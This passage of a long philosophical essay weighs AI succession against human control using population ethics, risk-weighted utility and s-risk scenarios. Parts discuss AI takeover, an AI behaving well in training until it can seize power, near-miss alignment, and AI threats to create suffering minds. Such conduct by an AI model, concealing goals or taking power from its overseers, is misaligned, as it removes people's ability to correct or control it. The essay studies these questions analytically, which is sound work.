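| Total utilitarianism | A larger sum of welfare | Suffering-filled, empty, modest, flourishing |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | A larger sum of welfare above a set level per life | Suffering-filled, modest, empty, flourishing, if modest lives fall below the level |
| Average utilitarianism | Higher average welfare | The same, if modest lives fall below the average so far |
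| Prioritarianism | A larger sum, in which gains to the worse off count for more | As for total utilitarianism, but bad lives within a modest future can push it below empty |
| Negative utilitarianism | Less suffering | Suffering-filled, then modest and flourishing according to how much suffering each contains, then empty |
| Perfectionism, using averages | Higher average achievement | Suffering-filled, modest, empty, flourishing, if achievement declines in the modest future |
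| Conservatism | Survival of valuable things that already exist | Depends on who lives in each future |

Total utilitarians add up everyone's lifetime welfare, counting lives worth living as positive and lives not worth living as negative. An empty future adds nothing, so any future with a positive total is better than an empty one. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* explains that on any additive view, such as this one, the value of future people grows in proportion to their number.

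The usual objection to the total view is that it implies that, for any population of wonderful lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023) examines several alternatives to the total view, including critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount, c, from each person's lifetime welfare before adding up the results.

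Ten billion people with a lifetime welfare of 5 each, on a scale where an excellent life is worth 100, have a total welfare of 50 billion. With a critical level of 10, each of them contributes −5, so their future is worth −50 billion, which is worse than an empty future. Adding more such people makes it worse still. The same arithmetic leads to what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion, that a modest future could rank below a smaller one full of misery. A billion lives at 5 contribute −5 billion, while a million lives at −50 contribute only −60 million. The sadistic conclusion seems at least as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion.

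Another reason to adopt a critical level, besides avoiding the repugnant conclusion, is that it favours one long life with a welfare of 10 over two short lives with 5 each, which matters for digital minds. Mogensen discusses the economist Robin Hanson's prediction of an economy run by emulated human minds, in which temporary copies would do most of the work. Each copy would exist for minutes or hours, long enough to finish one task. Even if a copy enjoyed its task, its lifetime welfare would presumably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. A total utilitarian could value this future highly, but Mogensen concludes that a critical-level utilitarian would have to call it a moral catastrophe.

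The critical-level view can affect the ranking even for someone who is unsure of it. If she has confidence p in total utilitarianism and 1 − p in a critical level of c, and averages the values the two theories assign, she will act roughly as if the critical level were (1 − p)c. With c = 10, the ten billion lives at 5 rank below an empty future if her confidence in the total view is below 50 per cent. This assumes that the theories measure value in the same units, which is controversial.

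### Averages

Average utilitarianism values an empty future at the average welfare of all other lives, rather than at zero. A modest future is better than an empty one only if it raises that average. Mogensen cites a result by Christian Tarsney and Teru Thomas that, if the population unaffected by a choice is large enough, average utilitarianism behaves roughly like a critical-level view with the critical level set at that population's average welfare.

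Most sentient beings that have lived on Earth were wild animals, and some philosophers fear that their lives were bad on average. If so, the effective critical level is negative, and a future of slightly miserable people could rank above emptiness because it would raise the average. Parfit described a similar case, in which most people live in hell and tyrants promise that any children they have will be tortured slightly less than they are. Average utilitarians must say that having the children would make things better.

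Most population ethicists find this absurd, but other people's judgements are less clear. Mogensen reports that when he and his colleagues showed people concrete examples, they tended to approve of adding unhappy people if this raised the average. When the question was abstract, people slightly disapproved, with a mean answer of 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. This inconsistency is a reason not to rely heavily on either answer. The average view also makes the value of humanity's future depend on how ancient animals felt and whether aliens are happy, which most philosophers count against it.

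### Giving priority to suffering

Prioritarians give more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is. They apply a concave function to each person's lifetime welfare before adding up the results, so each further unit of welfare counts for less. For example, the function 1 − e^(−w/50), where w is lifetime welfare, gives a life at 50 a value of about 0.63 and a life at −50 a value of about −1.72, so it takes about 2.7 lives at 50 to balance one at −50. Pettigrew's modest future includes possibilities in which many people are miserable. A total utilitarian could rank one of these possibilities above an empty future while a prioritarian ranked it below.

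Negative utilitarians go further and count only suffering. Critics have long objected that this view would favour painlessly killing everyone. Mogensen points out that the usual version of this objection overlooks other animals. Human extinction would leave wild animals alive, so it wouldn't produce an empty future and might not minimise suffering.

A less extreme view is that some lives are so terrible that no number of good lives can make up for even one of them. Mogensen (2022) shows in *The weight of suffering* that this view follows from premises many people accept. Many would agree that a large enough population of people in lifelong agony is worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living. They would also agree that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any given number of good ones.

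If one tortured life were no worse than some number of slightly bad lives, say a million, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million slightly bad ones. This contradicts the first judgement, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Since enough slightly bad lives outweigh any good population, one tortured life does too.

On this view, even a flourishing future would rank below emptiness if it contained one such life, as a future that size almost certainly would. Mogensen does not endorse the view. One could avoid this conclusion by denying that enough slightly bad lives can always outweigh good ones, perhaps because the best lives contain something that no amount of mild misery can cancel. One could also deny that all populations are comparable, but this helps little, since some number of tortured lives would still outweigh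 any good population. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that people can accept the view and still think extinction is not desirable all things considered, because other values and duties matter.

The view also fits badly with REU, whose formula depends on how much better or worse one outcome is than another. If every good life adds the same amount, no finite number is low enough to represent the tortured life. The chooser could compare the risk of tortured lives first and consider everything else only to break ties, but then a one-in-a-trillion difference in that risk could override any difference in the chance of flourishing, and her attitude to risk would have very little effect on her choice.

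REU has a different problem with the common belief that creating miserable people is bad while creating happy people is neutral. Defenders of this belief usually say that adding a happy person makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. If it made the world equally good, then a world with an extra person at welfare level 5 and a world with the same person at level 6 would both be exactly as good as a world without that person, and therefore as good as each other, even though the one at level 6 is better. But on the defenders' view, an empty future and a flourishing one may have no order at all, and REU can't be calculated without ranking the outcomes. A chooser could calculate it under every ranking her view permits and trust only the conclusions that hold under all of them, but this would leave her with fewer conclusions.

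### Valuing humanity and its achievements

Perfectionists value excellence in science, art, politics and other pursuits, apart from the welfare of the people who achieve it. A suffering-filled future might lack such excellence without containing any corresponding bads, as with the cultural goods that Pettigrew considered. Judged by excellence alone, it would then not be far below an empty future, and cautious choosers would have less reason to focus on it.

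But perfectionism can still count against a modest future. Mogensen finds it more plausible to average achievements than to add them up, because a director's career can be more impressive if it ends before the weaker films. Likewise, a million comfortable years with little achievement could lower humanity's average. Parfit apparently thought that only the highest achievements mattered. He expected these to lie in the future, so survival looked better to him.

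Conservatism, in the sense used by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, is a preference for keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. It is the view most directly opposed to AI succession. A conservative might prefer a modest human-led future to a flourishing AI-led one, so the four labels no longer determine the ranking. This attitude is common and appeals to many people. But Mogensen argues that if humanity's future would contain so much suffering that extinction would be better in terms of total welfare, humanity probably isn't valuable enough on the whole to deserve conserving. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy.

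### Successors that feel nothing

Where an AI-led future ranks depends largely on whether the AI successors would matter morally. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* discusses sentientism, the view that only beings with pleasant or unpleasant experiences matter morally. On this view, unconscious successors would leave the future empty, however much they built. An empty future would rank last if no suffering-filled future were possible, and somewhere in the middle otherwise.

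Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, proposes designing AI so that no serious theory of consciousness could apply to it. He wants to prevent AI suffering, and he also expects such systems to be better servants, since they would have no moral claims of their own to place above humanity's and people would have no reason to treat them as worthy successors. If these systems took over anyway, his design would have ruled out flourishing successors as well as miserable ones.

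Suppose that conscious successors had a 30 per cent chance of a flourishing future worth 100, a 50 per cent chance of a modest one worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of a suffering-filled one worth −100. Unconscious successors would certainly produce an empty future, worth 0. The conscious successors have the higher expected utility, at 15. But under the risk function r(x) = x², they are worth −100 + (0.64 × 110) + (0.09 × 90) = −21.5, so a cautious chooser would prefer the unconscious successors. If the chance of the suffering-filled future were 5 per cent and that of the modest one 65 per cent, the conscious successors would be worth 7.4 and she would prefer them. With these values and a fixed 30 per cent chance of flourishing, she would prefer the conscious successors whenever the chance of the suffering-filled future was below about 8.6 per cent.

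Nobody knows how likely unconscious successors are. Hoel reports that a recent attempt to combine theories of consciousness produced probabilities from 1 to 80 per cent, depending on the assumptions. That approach assesses particular AI systems, so it is little help in judging whatever might eventually take over.

Unconscious successors might not leave the future empty either. In an interview that Qureshi and Wiblin published for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Mogensen argued that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a being to matter morally. A creature on the sea floor that experienced only occasional faint brightness would be conscious, but it is hard to see what anyone could owe it. A machine with real desires might benefit from fulfilling them even if it felt nothing. It might also have a claim to be left alone if it could reflect on its goals and govern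 itself, though Mogensen suspects that such autonomy requires consciousness. If having desires is enough to matter morally, a civilisation of unfeeling machines could flourish, or it could be full of frustrated beings and rank below an empty future.

This uncertainty also weakens the case for treating extinction as the safe option. Pettigrew's model gives extinction a single known value, but Mogensen objects that a misaligned AI might cause the extinction and then control what happens in this part of the universe. People's values are easier to predict than such an AI's, so someone averse to risk may have more reason to keep humans around.

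### What would be lost if AI replaced humanity?

Equivalence views are one of three broad positions in existential ethics, the study of whether human extinction would be good or bad. On these views, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens, and the absence of later generations isn't a further harm. If an AI killed everyone, that would be the worst possible catastrophe, but if it honestly persuaded people to stop having children and they died out peacefully, nothing bad would have happened. An equivalence theorist could still object to miserable successors because they would suffer.

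On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because of everything that would no longer exist, such as future happiness, art or friendship. How much would be lost through AI succession therefore depends on what the successors are like. Some longtermists define humanity broadly enough to include artificial descendants with at least our moral status. If such descendants violently replaced the human species, these longtermists could consider it a monstrous crime but not human extinction. For someone who values specifically human relationships and traditions, even a peaceful handover to happy machines could be a great loss.

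Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, although most reject killing as a means. Simon Knutsson, who discusses how an empty world could be better than a populated one, considers it fine to argue that people should stop having children but rejects violence. Someone who favours extinction because life contains so much suffering has little reason to welcome conscious AI successors, who could suffer in much greater numbers, and would prefer unconscious ones.

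### The modest human-led future

Many people who worry about AI succession consider a modest human-led future the safe choice, and on the total view it ranks between an empty future and a flourishing one. Suppose human control has a 10 per cent chance of ending in emptiness, an 80 per cent chance of a modest future and a 10 per cent chance of flourishing. With r(x) = x², these outcomes receive weights of 0.19, 0.80 and 0.01.

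On a critical-level view that ranks the modest future last, its weight rises to 0.96 and the weight of the empty future falls to 0.03, with the same probabilities and risk function. A cautious chooser who holds this view is almost entirely concerned with avoiding the long, mediocre future that the total utilitarian was relying on for safety, and she has much less reason to mind being replaced by machines that feel nothing.

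## Could suffering on a vast scale arise under human control as well as under AI?

People have already caused suffering on a huge scale, and future technology could let them cause far more. The last example left this out by giving human control no chance of leading to a suffering-filled future. Many people who see AI succession as a gamble and human control as the safe option make the same assumption. To compare the two options, we need to know how such a future could come about and who would have to be in charge for it to happen.

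*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of outcome that could count as suffering on a vast scale. In an astronomical suffering outcome, part of a gigantic population suffers terribly, and their total suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly miserable lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, people with mostly miserable lives outnumber those with mostly happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

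If a civilisation had a quadrillion inhabitants and 0.1 per cent of them were in agony, a trillion people would be suffering, several times the number who have ever lived. Most definitions would count this as an s-risk, yet a total utilitarian could still think the civilisation was flourishing because of the other 99.9 per cent. Only the pan-generational case is close to the suffering-filled future in Pettigrew's model. Evidence that s-risks are likely is therefore not always evidence that the future could be worse than nothing.

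### Incidental, deliberate and natural suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing these outcomes, published DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which sorts them by cause. Incidental suffering is a side effect of powerful agents pursuing other goals. What DiGiovanni calls "agential" suffering is caused intentionally, as an end or as a means. Natural suffering happens without any agent's involvement.

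| Route | Kind of suffering | Who would have to be in control? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule by a cruel or vengeful person | Deliberate | Humans |
| Animal farming on a larger scale | Incidental | Humans, or AI that serves their tastes |
| Wild animals spread to other planets | Incidental | Humans, or AI that shares their love of nature |
| Mistreated digital workers and simulated beings | Incidental | Either |
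| Competition that rewards misery | Incidental | Nobody |
| Threats and wars between powerful agents | Deliberate | Either, if power is divided |
| Workers that feel pain, built by an indifferent AI | Incidental | AI |
| AI with values that are nearly right | Deliberate | AI |
| Animals already living on other planets | Natural | Neither |

Natural suffering depends least on who is in control. Billions of planets in the Milky Way may be able to support life, and animals on some of them may already suffer from hunger, disease and predators. Whoever reached those planets could help the animals or leave them alone. DiGiovanni suggests that future people might leave them alone for the same reasons people do little for wild animals on Earth: they don't care, they have other priorities, or they fear making things worse.

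### How it could happen under human control

Tyranny is the most obvious way that vast suffering could arise under human control. Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together, so people who enjoy causing suffering may also be unusually manipulative and keen on power. In the past, even the worst dictators eventually died or lost power. But a dictator with advanced AI might be able to watch everybody, rule without human supporters and live much longer.

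Revenge may be a greater danger than sadism because far more people approve of it. Many believe that serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them. DiGiovanni notes that this belief appears throughout history and may well persist unless people argue against it. Sotala and Gloor imagine a society that keeps criminals alive indefinitely to torture them, and another that fills its computer games with conscious opponents. One player can already kill thousands of opponents in a game, so these victims could greatly outnumber the players.

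Most large-scale suffering has needed much less malice than this. People killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020, mainly because factory farming is a cheap way to produce food. Sotala and Gloor report a hopeful reply from the writer West, who argues that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". If growing meat from cells became cheaper than raising animals, laziness would help the animals, as it partly helped enslaved people when machines became more efficient than forced labour. The reply is reasonable for farming, and a civilisation that could cross interstellar space would probably have better ways to feed itself than raising animals. But laziness would not prevent suffering in cases where the most efficient way to do something causes it.

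Digital minds, meaning computer systems with experiences, could suffer on a vast scale under human control. If people wrongly believed that these minds felt nothing, they might make billions or trillions of them work without rest. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) mentions distressing simulations run for purposes as trivial as marketing or customer service. Computers also work much faster than brains, so a digital mind might fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours, as *Digital Minds* points out. Even at a thousand times human speed, it would have nearly three years of experience every day.

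Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, regards the ability to create vast numbers of new beings as a basic risk factor. If the number of beings were fixed, their misery would have some limit, however long they lived. Both humans and AI systems could have the ability to create new beings on this scale.

Developers might design digital minds to enjoy their work, and might have a commercial reason to do so if happy minds were more productive. Hanson expects emulated human minds to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor observe that his optimism depends on productivity and happiness going together. If anxious workers turned out to be more productive, competition could fill the economy with them even if no company or government wanted it.

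People who love nature could also spread suffering by seeding other planets with wildlife and leaving it to evolve. Each planet might repeat something like the hunger, disease and predation of Earth's history. DiGiovanni thinks the incentives to do this may be fairly weak, but many people already value undisturbed nature for its own sake, and they would not accept digital minds as a substitute.

### How it could happen under AI control

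An AI pursuing only some unrelated goal might build robots or software agents to do the work. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, so the AI might build workers that feel pain if this were the most efficient design. They might not feel much pleasure. Sotala and Gloor draw on a theory that negative emotions trigger particular reactions, such as fleeing, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build an individual's skills and resources. An AI that tightly controlled its workers might need those reactions but have little use for workers that explore and develop skills independently.

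How much suffering an indifferent AI would cause depends on how complicated a system must be to suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, the AI would probably create huge numbers of suffering programs by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, the AI might create few or none.

The AI could also run simulations detailed enough to contain conscious beings. It might simulate people to study their psychology, or rerun the evolution of life to estimate how common other civilisations are. People with the same computers might do this too. Even an AI with recognisably moral goals could accept suffering to achieve them. Nick Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. A utilitarian AI that took this number literally might send out robots that suffer rather than take the time to design ones that don't.

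Conflict between powerful AI systems could cause deliberate suffering even if none of them wanted it for its own sake. One might threaten to create millions of tortured minds unless another gave up territory. Both would be better off with a deal, but the same is true of most countries that go to war, and DiGiovanni thinks that the known causes of war between rational opponents would apply to AI systems too. However, this kind of threat works only against someone who cares about suffering, so a humane civilisation, or an AI that shared its values, would be a much better target than an AI that cared only about making paperclips.

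The same problem arises when an AI's values are nearly right. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with a random goal probably wouldn't try to increase it. But an AI trained to care about suffering has to represent it somehow, and a small error could then reverse its aim. In a harmless example from 2019, OpenAI researchers tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly. Because of a bug, they trained it to produce as much of that text as possible.

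A near miss can be less than a complete reversal. Sotala and Gloor describe opponents of anaesthesia in Victorian London, who worried that women in labour would have improper dreams and thought preventing these was more important than relieving the pain. An AI that learned its values from human history could give such ideas too much weight and enforce them across a galaxy.

### Would aligning AI prevent it?

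Superintelligence could prevent many of these outcomes too. Sotala and Gloor argue that a single superintelligent system powerful enough to overrule everyone else could stop destructive competition, forbid cruelty and prevent the creation of suffering minds. They doubt that a world government or a gradual convergence of values would achieve this soon. Without such an authority, they think competition could push civilisation in more or less random directions, and most random changes would be bad for the things people value.

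This view of uncontrolled development may be too gloomy. People living in slums report more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders tend to expect, though Sotala and Gloor note that life satisfaction is not the same as freedom from suffering. They also discuss researcher Carl Shulman's argument that even a weak preference for kindness might make the future good on balance. If some people used their resources to produce as much happiness as possible, and fewer people did the same for misery, there would be more happiness than misery. This assumes that a unit of energy can produce as much pleasure as pain, and nobody knows whether it can. The argument also doesn't apply if one ruler can prevent everyone else from creating happiness.

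A superintelligence powerful enough to abolish suffering could also spread it, so the outcome would depend on its values. Sotala and Gloor recommend general work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Since most people don't want vast suffering, an aligned AI should try to prevent it.

DiGiovanni is less confident, saying that alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent vast suffering. It isn't sufficient because an aligned AI could faithfully serve a sadist, or ordinary people who didn't care about digital minds. Sotala and Gloor give a similar example: if the first superintelligence followed instructions to give each person a galaxy and let them do whatever they liked there, some people would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty.

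An AI doesn't have to be aligned to avoid causing vast suffering, because it could be useless for human purposes without being cruel. It might be enough to give AI systems a strong tendency to settle conflicts peacefully, or a modest goal to fall back on if training them in human values failed. This could be much easier than making them share all human values. The fallback goal has to be chosen carefully, though, because if that goal were to reduce suffering, other AI systems would have a reason to threaten to cause it.

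A little more alignment could make things worse. An AI with values unrelated to ours might wipe out humanity and leave an empty future, while a nearly aligned AI might keep conscious beings around and get their welfare wrong. For this reason among others, DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks. But a nearly aligned AI would have to go wrong in a rather specific way to cause vast suffering. Better alignment would also make an AI less likely to create suffering workers out of indifference, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

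### Would takeover by a human be worse?

Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that either AI systems or a group of people using them could seize power from humanity. In January 2025, the researcher Tom Davidson compared these possibilities in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* and leaned towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson first compares the typical AI with the typical human. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas AI developers try to reward only good behaviour and can monitor their systems far more closely than a society can monitor its members. He found the AI systems of the time nicer, more patient and more honest than most people. If this remained true, the typical AI would meet human moral standards better than the typical human.

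But a typical human or AI wouldn't take over the world, so the right comparison is between those that would. Davidson worries that AI values could turn out to be almost anything, whereas we know roughly what people want. If only agents with bad values seize power, this wider range could make an AI that seizes power worse than a human who does, even if AI systems were better on average.

Suppose that scores for people's values followed a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for AI systems' values followed one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If every person and AI system scoring below −1 seized power, about 16 per cent of each group would do so. The humans among them would average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.

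Davidson gives this point only limited weight, because a willingness to seize power is not the same as having bad long-term goals. An AI might take over because its developers failed to make it accept human control, even though they had succeeded in making it kind. The selection could be more damaging with humans, because people vary greatly in how moral they are, and somebody who grabbed absolute power would probably be self-obsessed and ruthless. Davidson thinks humans are also more likely to hurt others out of sadism or revenge, which an AI with strange values would have no reason to do.

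A single score for how good someone's values are doesn't distinguish an AI that fills space with useless machinery from a dictator who fills it with prisoners. The wide range of possible AI values may produce many empty futures and few filled with suffering. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding suffering could therefore fear human takeover more than AI takeover, even if human takeover had the better average outcome.

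Davidson also has several doubts. A ruler with unlimited wealth would have less to gain from mistreating people and might behave better once secure. Future AI systems would probably spend much more of their training on automated tasks such as programming, which reward success rather than kindness. An AI trained this way might waste much of the future, though he would still expect it to create a lot of value.

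### Replies to Davidson

Davidson also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, and several readers thought he was too optimistic about AI. The commenter evhub thought he was right if alignment is easy but not if it is hard. On this view, the difficulty of alignment affects both how likely an AI is to take over and how bad its values would be if it did. Evhub expected training to depend increasingly on rewards for results, which would make alignment harder. Another reader argued that a very capable AI's kindness during training is weak evidence of its goals, because it would behave well whatever its goals were until it had the chance to take over.

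Others argued that an AI would be much more likely than a human ruler to cause extinction, since nearly everything people want, including being feared, requires other people. One reader answered that a dictator might prefer artificial companions and replace almost everyone. Whichever is right, a higher risk of extinction doesn't clearly count against AI when comparing the risks of extreme suffering, because a ruler who keeps people alive in order to be feared is worse for them than one who has no use for them.

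A better reply to Davidson's worry about cruelty is that a dictator's victims would mostly be nearby. Few people have strong wishes about distant galaxies, so most of the universe might remain pleasant. But distance would limit the harm from personal sadism more than the harm from an ideology, because people often have strong opinions about how everyone else should live. A tyrant who feared rivals might also interfere with distant settlements.

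Readers also disagreed about whether strange AI values would be harmless. One listed many human motives for cruelty, including religious dogma, envy and the wish to preserve traditions, and argued that an AI would have few of them. Another thought that if alignment is hard, an AI would be about as likely to end up with goals exactly opposite to ours as with the right ones. Both outcomes might be very unlikely, but even a tiny chance of exactly opposite goals could account for most of the risk of extreme suffering. Davidson's argument rules this out only if an AI that learned human concepts would not learn to value them in reverse.

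All of this concerns takeovers, so it gives no reason to think that an AI would be safer than a democracy with independent courts and regular elections, where many people can block someone who wants to be cruel. Davidson's selection effect raises the risk of vast suffering under human control only to the extent that human control is likely to turn into rule by a few.

### Handing over decisions on purpose

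A voluntary handover might avoid selecting for ruthless rulers. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided they think carefully about ethics and change their minds when they find good arguments.

Much of the case for AI succession is about avoiding atrocities. Nearly every past society did things that now seem monstrous, including slavery, torture and needless war, so it would be surprising if ours were the first to get everything right. Most people have never considered whether the suffering of wild animals matters. If they were equally careless about digital minds, or spread factory farming across the galaxy, the result could be far worse than anything in history. AI systems that examined each decision on moral grounds would be less likely to make such mistakes. If digital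 minds had political rights, they could also defend their own interests.

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over power to today's systems. They would first have to show that they weren't hiding other motives, that they had stable preferences and that they were better than people at philosophy. They would also have to prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and then advise humans on important decisions before making them alone. These conditions are sensible, but running a company well is weak evidence of how an AI would run a galaxy, and an AI could meet all of them and still behave differently once nobody could overrule it.

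The proposal is also vulnerable to near misses. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that a good compromise between moral theories might use the resources of space to create as many happy digital minds as possible. An AI with this goal and a slightly mistaken idea of happiness could create as many unhappy minds instead. Knutsson lists as a possible risk factor the belief that adding more good lives is important even if it brings more extreme suffering. A morally reflective AI might reach this belief by careful argument, and the belief would be correct according to some moral theories.

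Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why even a slow, peaceful handover is worrying. People influence the economy and the state partly because these depend on human work and thought. As AI replaced that work and thought, voting and consumer choice could lose their power. People who later discovered that the new order was causing immense suffering might then be unable to stop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that losing control could be worrying even if it were improbable, because it could cause human extinction.

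That reasoning also applies to human rule, where even a small chance of permanent tyranny would be worrying because of how bad it would be. People have more experience of removing human rulers than AI ones, but not human rulers with superintelligent AI on their side. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a planned handover could encourage companies or governments to seize control of the AI due to receive power, and suggests an international project or a requirement that several different AI systems agree. Neither safeguard would be easy to arrange, and without them an attempted handover to AI could end as a human takeover.

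### What probabilities have people published?

The published probabilities are judgements about how plausible the different routes to vast suffering seem. None rests on frequency data, because nobody has observed a civilisation with this kind of technology either end in misery or avoid it.

Sotala and Gloor say that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, based on the range of ways s-risks could arise, but they don't estimate either probability. DiGiovanni says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, partly because there is no direct evidence for them and most agents want to use the future for something other than causing pain. Both claims can be true, because Sotala and Gloor include futures in which only a small fraction of a huge population suffers, and these are surely more likely than futures in which misery outweighs everything else.

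The closest thing to a survey estimate comes from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), for which Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts on AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They asked whether the total welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one existed, assuming that the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040. Of the 52 who answered, 20 per cent expected it to be negative. The median answer was 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as neutral.

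That 20 per cent is about ten people out of 52, not a 20 per cent chance of a suffering-filled future. The question covered only digital minds in the first decade, and it didn't specify whether humans or AI would be in control. The survey probably also included too many people who think digital minds are likely or important, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge. Still, the result suggests that negative welfare, at least in the early years, doesn't seem far-fetched to people who have thought about the subject.

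One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, put the chance of developing AI systems capable of suffering at one in a million, but thought that the suffering could then be many orders of magnitude worse than that of all factory farming so far. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median probability that people would ever create digital minds was 73 per cent, which is 730,000 times higher. The anonymous expert was writing about current methods of developing AI, which may explain part of the gap.

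Suppose digital minds were the only route to disaster. If the chance of creating them were one in a million, Pettigrew's figure of 1 in 10 million would mean that a tenth of the futures with such minds were filled with suffering. If the chance were 73 per cent, fewer than one in seven million of those futures would be. His figure could therefore look rather high or extremely low, depending on a disputed question about machine consciousness.

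Even actual data might not settle the matter. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, discusses an estimate of existential risk that extends a trend from past events to much larger ones. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the trend's slope varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period studied. For an event a thousand times larger, the steeper slope would give a probability about 30,000 times lower than the shallower one. Researchers who study s-risks don't have even this kind of trend to extend. Slavery and factory farming show that some of the mechanisms are real, but not how often a civilisation that can create trillions of minds would torment them.

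## What happens to caution about AI succession when both futures can go terribly wrong?

Nobody knows how likely a suffering-filled future is under human control or under AI, but we can test which option a cautious chooser would prefer at different probabilities. The probabilities and values in the three comparisons below are invented for illustration and aren't estimates. A suffering-filled future is worth −100, an empty one 0, a modest one 10 and a flourishing one 100. The chooser's risk function is r(x) = x².

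| Comparison | Option | Suffering-filled | Empty | Modest | Flourishing | Expected utility | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail under AI only | Human control | 0% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35 | 14.5 |
| | AI succession | 5% | 30% | 20% | 45% | 42 | 12.7 |
| Equal tails | Human control | 5% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 30 | 4.75 |
| | AI succession | 5% | 30% | 20% | 45% | 42 | 12.7 |
| Larger tails | Human control | 10% | 10% | 50% | 30% | 25 | −4.5 |
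| | AI succession | 15% | 20% | 20% | 45% | 32 | −5.3 |

In these cases, human control usually leads to a modest future, while succession is more likely to lead to either a flourishing future or an empty one. Succession always has the higher expected utility. The cautious chooser prefers human control when only AI could bring about a suffering-filled future. If human control carries the same 5 per cent chance of such a future, she prefers succession by a wide margin. When the chances are 10 and 15 per cent, she narrowly prefers human control, but she would prefer the certainty of an empty future to either option.

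### When only AI has a suffering tail

For these values, the REU formula simplifies to:

REU = −100 × [1 − r(1 − s)] + 10 × r(m) + 90 × r(f)

Here s, m and f are the probabilities of the suffering tail, at least a modest future, and a flourishing future. Raising s lowers only the probability of the empty future, so m and f stay the same in all three comparisons. They are 0.8 and 0.3 for human control, and 0.65 and 0.45 for succession. Without the tail's contribution, human control is always worth 14.5 and succession 22.45.

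So caution by itself doesn't favour human control here. The same cautious chooser would prefer succession if the AI's suffering-filled futures were empty instead. The next table shows how far succession is ahead of or behind human control when only the AI-led future has a tail of suffering.

| Part of the comparison | Expected utility | REU |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering tail | −5 | −9.75 |
| Chance of at least a modest future | −1.5 | −2.18 |
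| Chance of a flourishing future | +13.5 | +10.13 |
| Total | +7 | −1.8 |

Switching from expected utility to REU lowers the value of succession by 8.8 points, and more than half of that drop comes from the extra weight REU gives the worst outcome. In Pettigrew's model, nearly all of the effect came from REU shrinking the weight on a tiny chance of flourishing. REU shrinks the weight on a 45 per cent chance much less, so the extra weight on the worst outcome matters more here.

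The result depends on how cautious the chooser is. With r(x) = xᵏ, she prefers human control only if k is above about 1.82. At that threshold, Sheila, the birdwatcher, would accept a guaranteed 28 birds in place of an even chance of 100 or none. Buchak would allow this much caution. Someone who required at least 35 birds, the level of caution Pettigrew calls moderate, would choose succession.

The assumption that human control has no suffering tail matters even more. If we raise the human tail from zero and keep the AI's at 5 per cent, the chooser with r(x) = x² switches to succession once the human tail passes about 0.9 per cent. To defend human control with these numbers, one would have to argue that permanent tyranny, the mass mistreatment of digital minds and all similar possibilities together have less than a 1 in 100 chance, which is a stronger claim than that they are unlikely.

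The size of the best and worst futures matters too. Pettigrew points out that artificial minds would exist in large numbers only in long futures, so counting them could make the best future better and the worst one worse without changing the value of near-term extinction. This strengthens the case for extinction in his model, but it can strengthen the case for succession in the comparison where only AI control risks the worst future. If the worst future is valued at −1,000, the best at 1,000 and the modest one still at 10, human control is worth 95.5 and succession 107.2.

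This is because human control was attractive mainly for its good chance of a modest future, which now hardly counts. The choice now depends on succession's better chance of flourishing and its risk of misery, and at this level of caution the chance of flourishing counts for slightly more. If the modest future's value were negligible, the chooser would need k above about 2.15 to prefer human control. People who think the future could be astronomically good or bad therefore have to be more cautious to reject succession on these probabilities.

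### When the tails are equal

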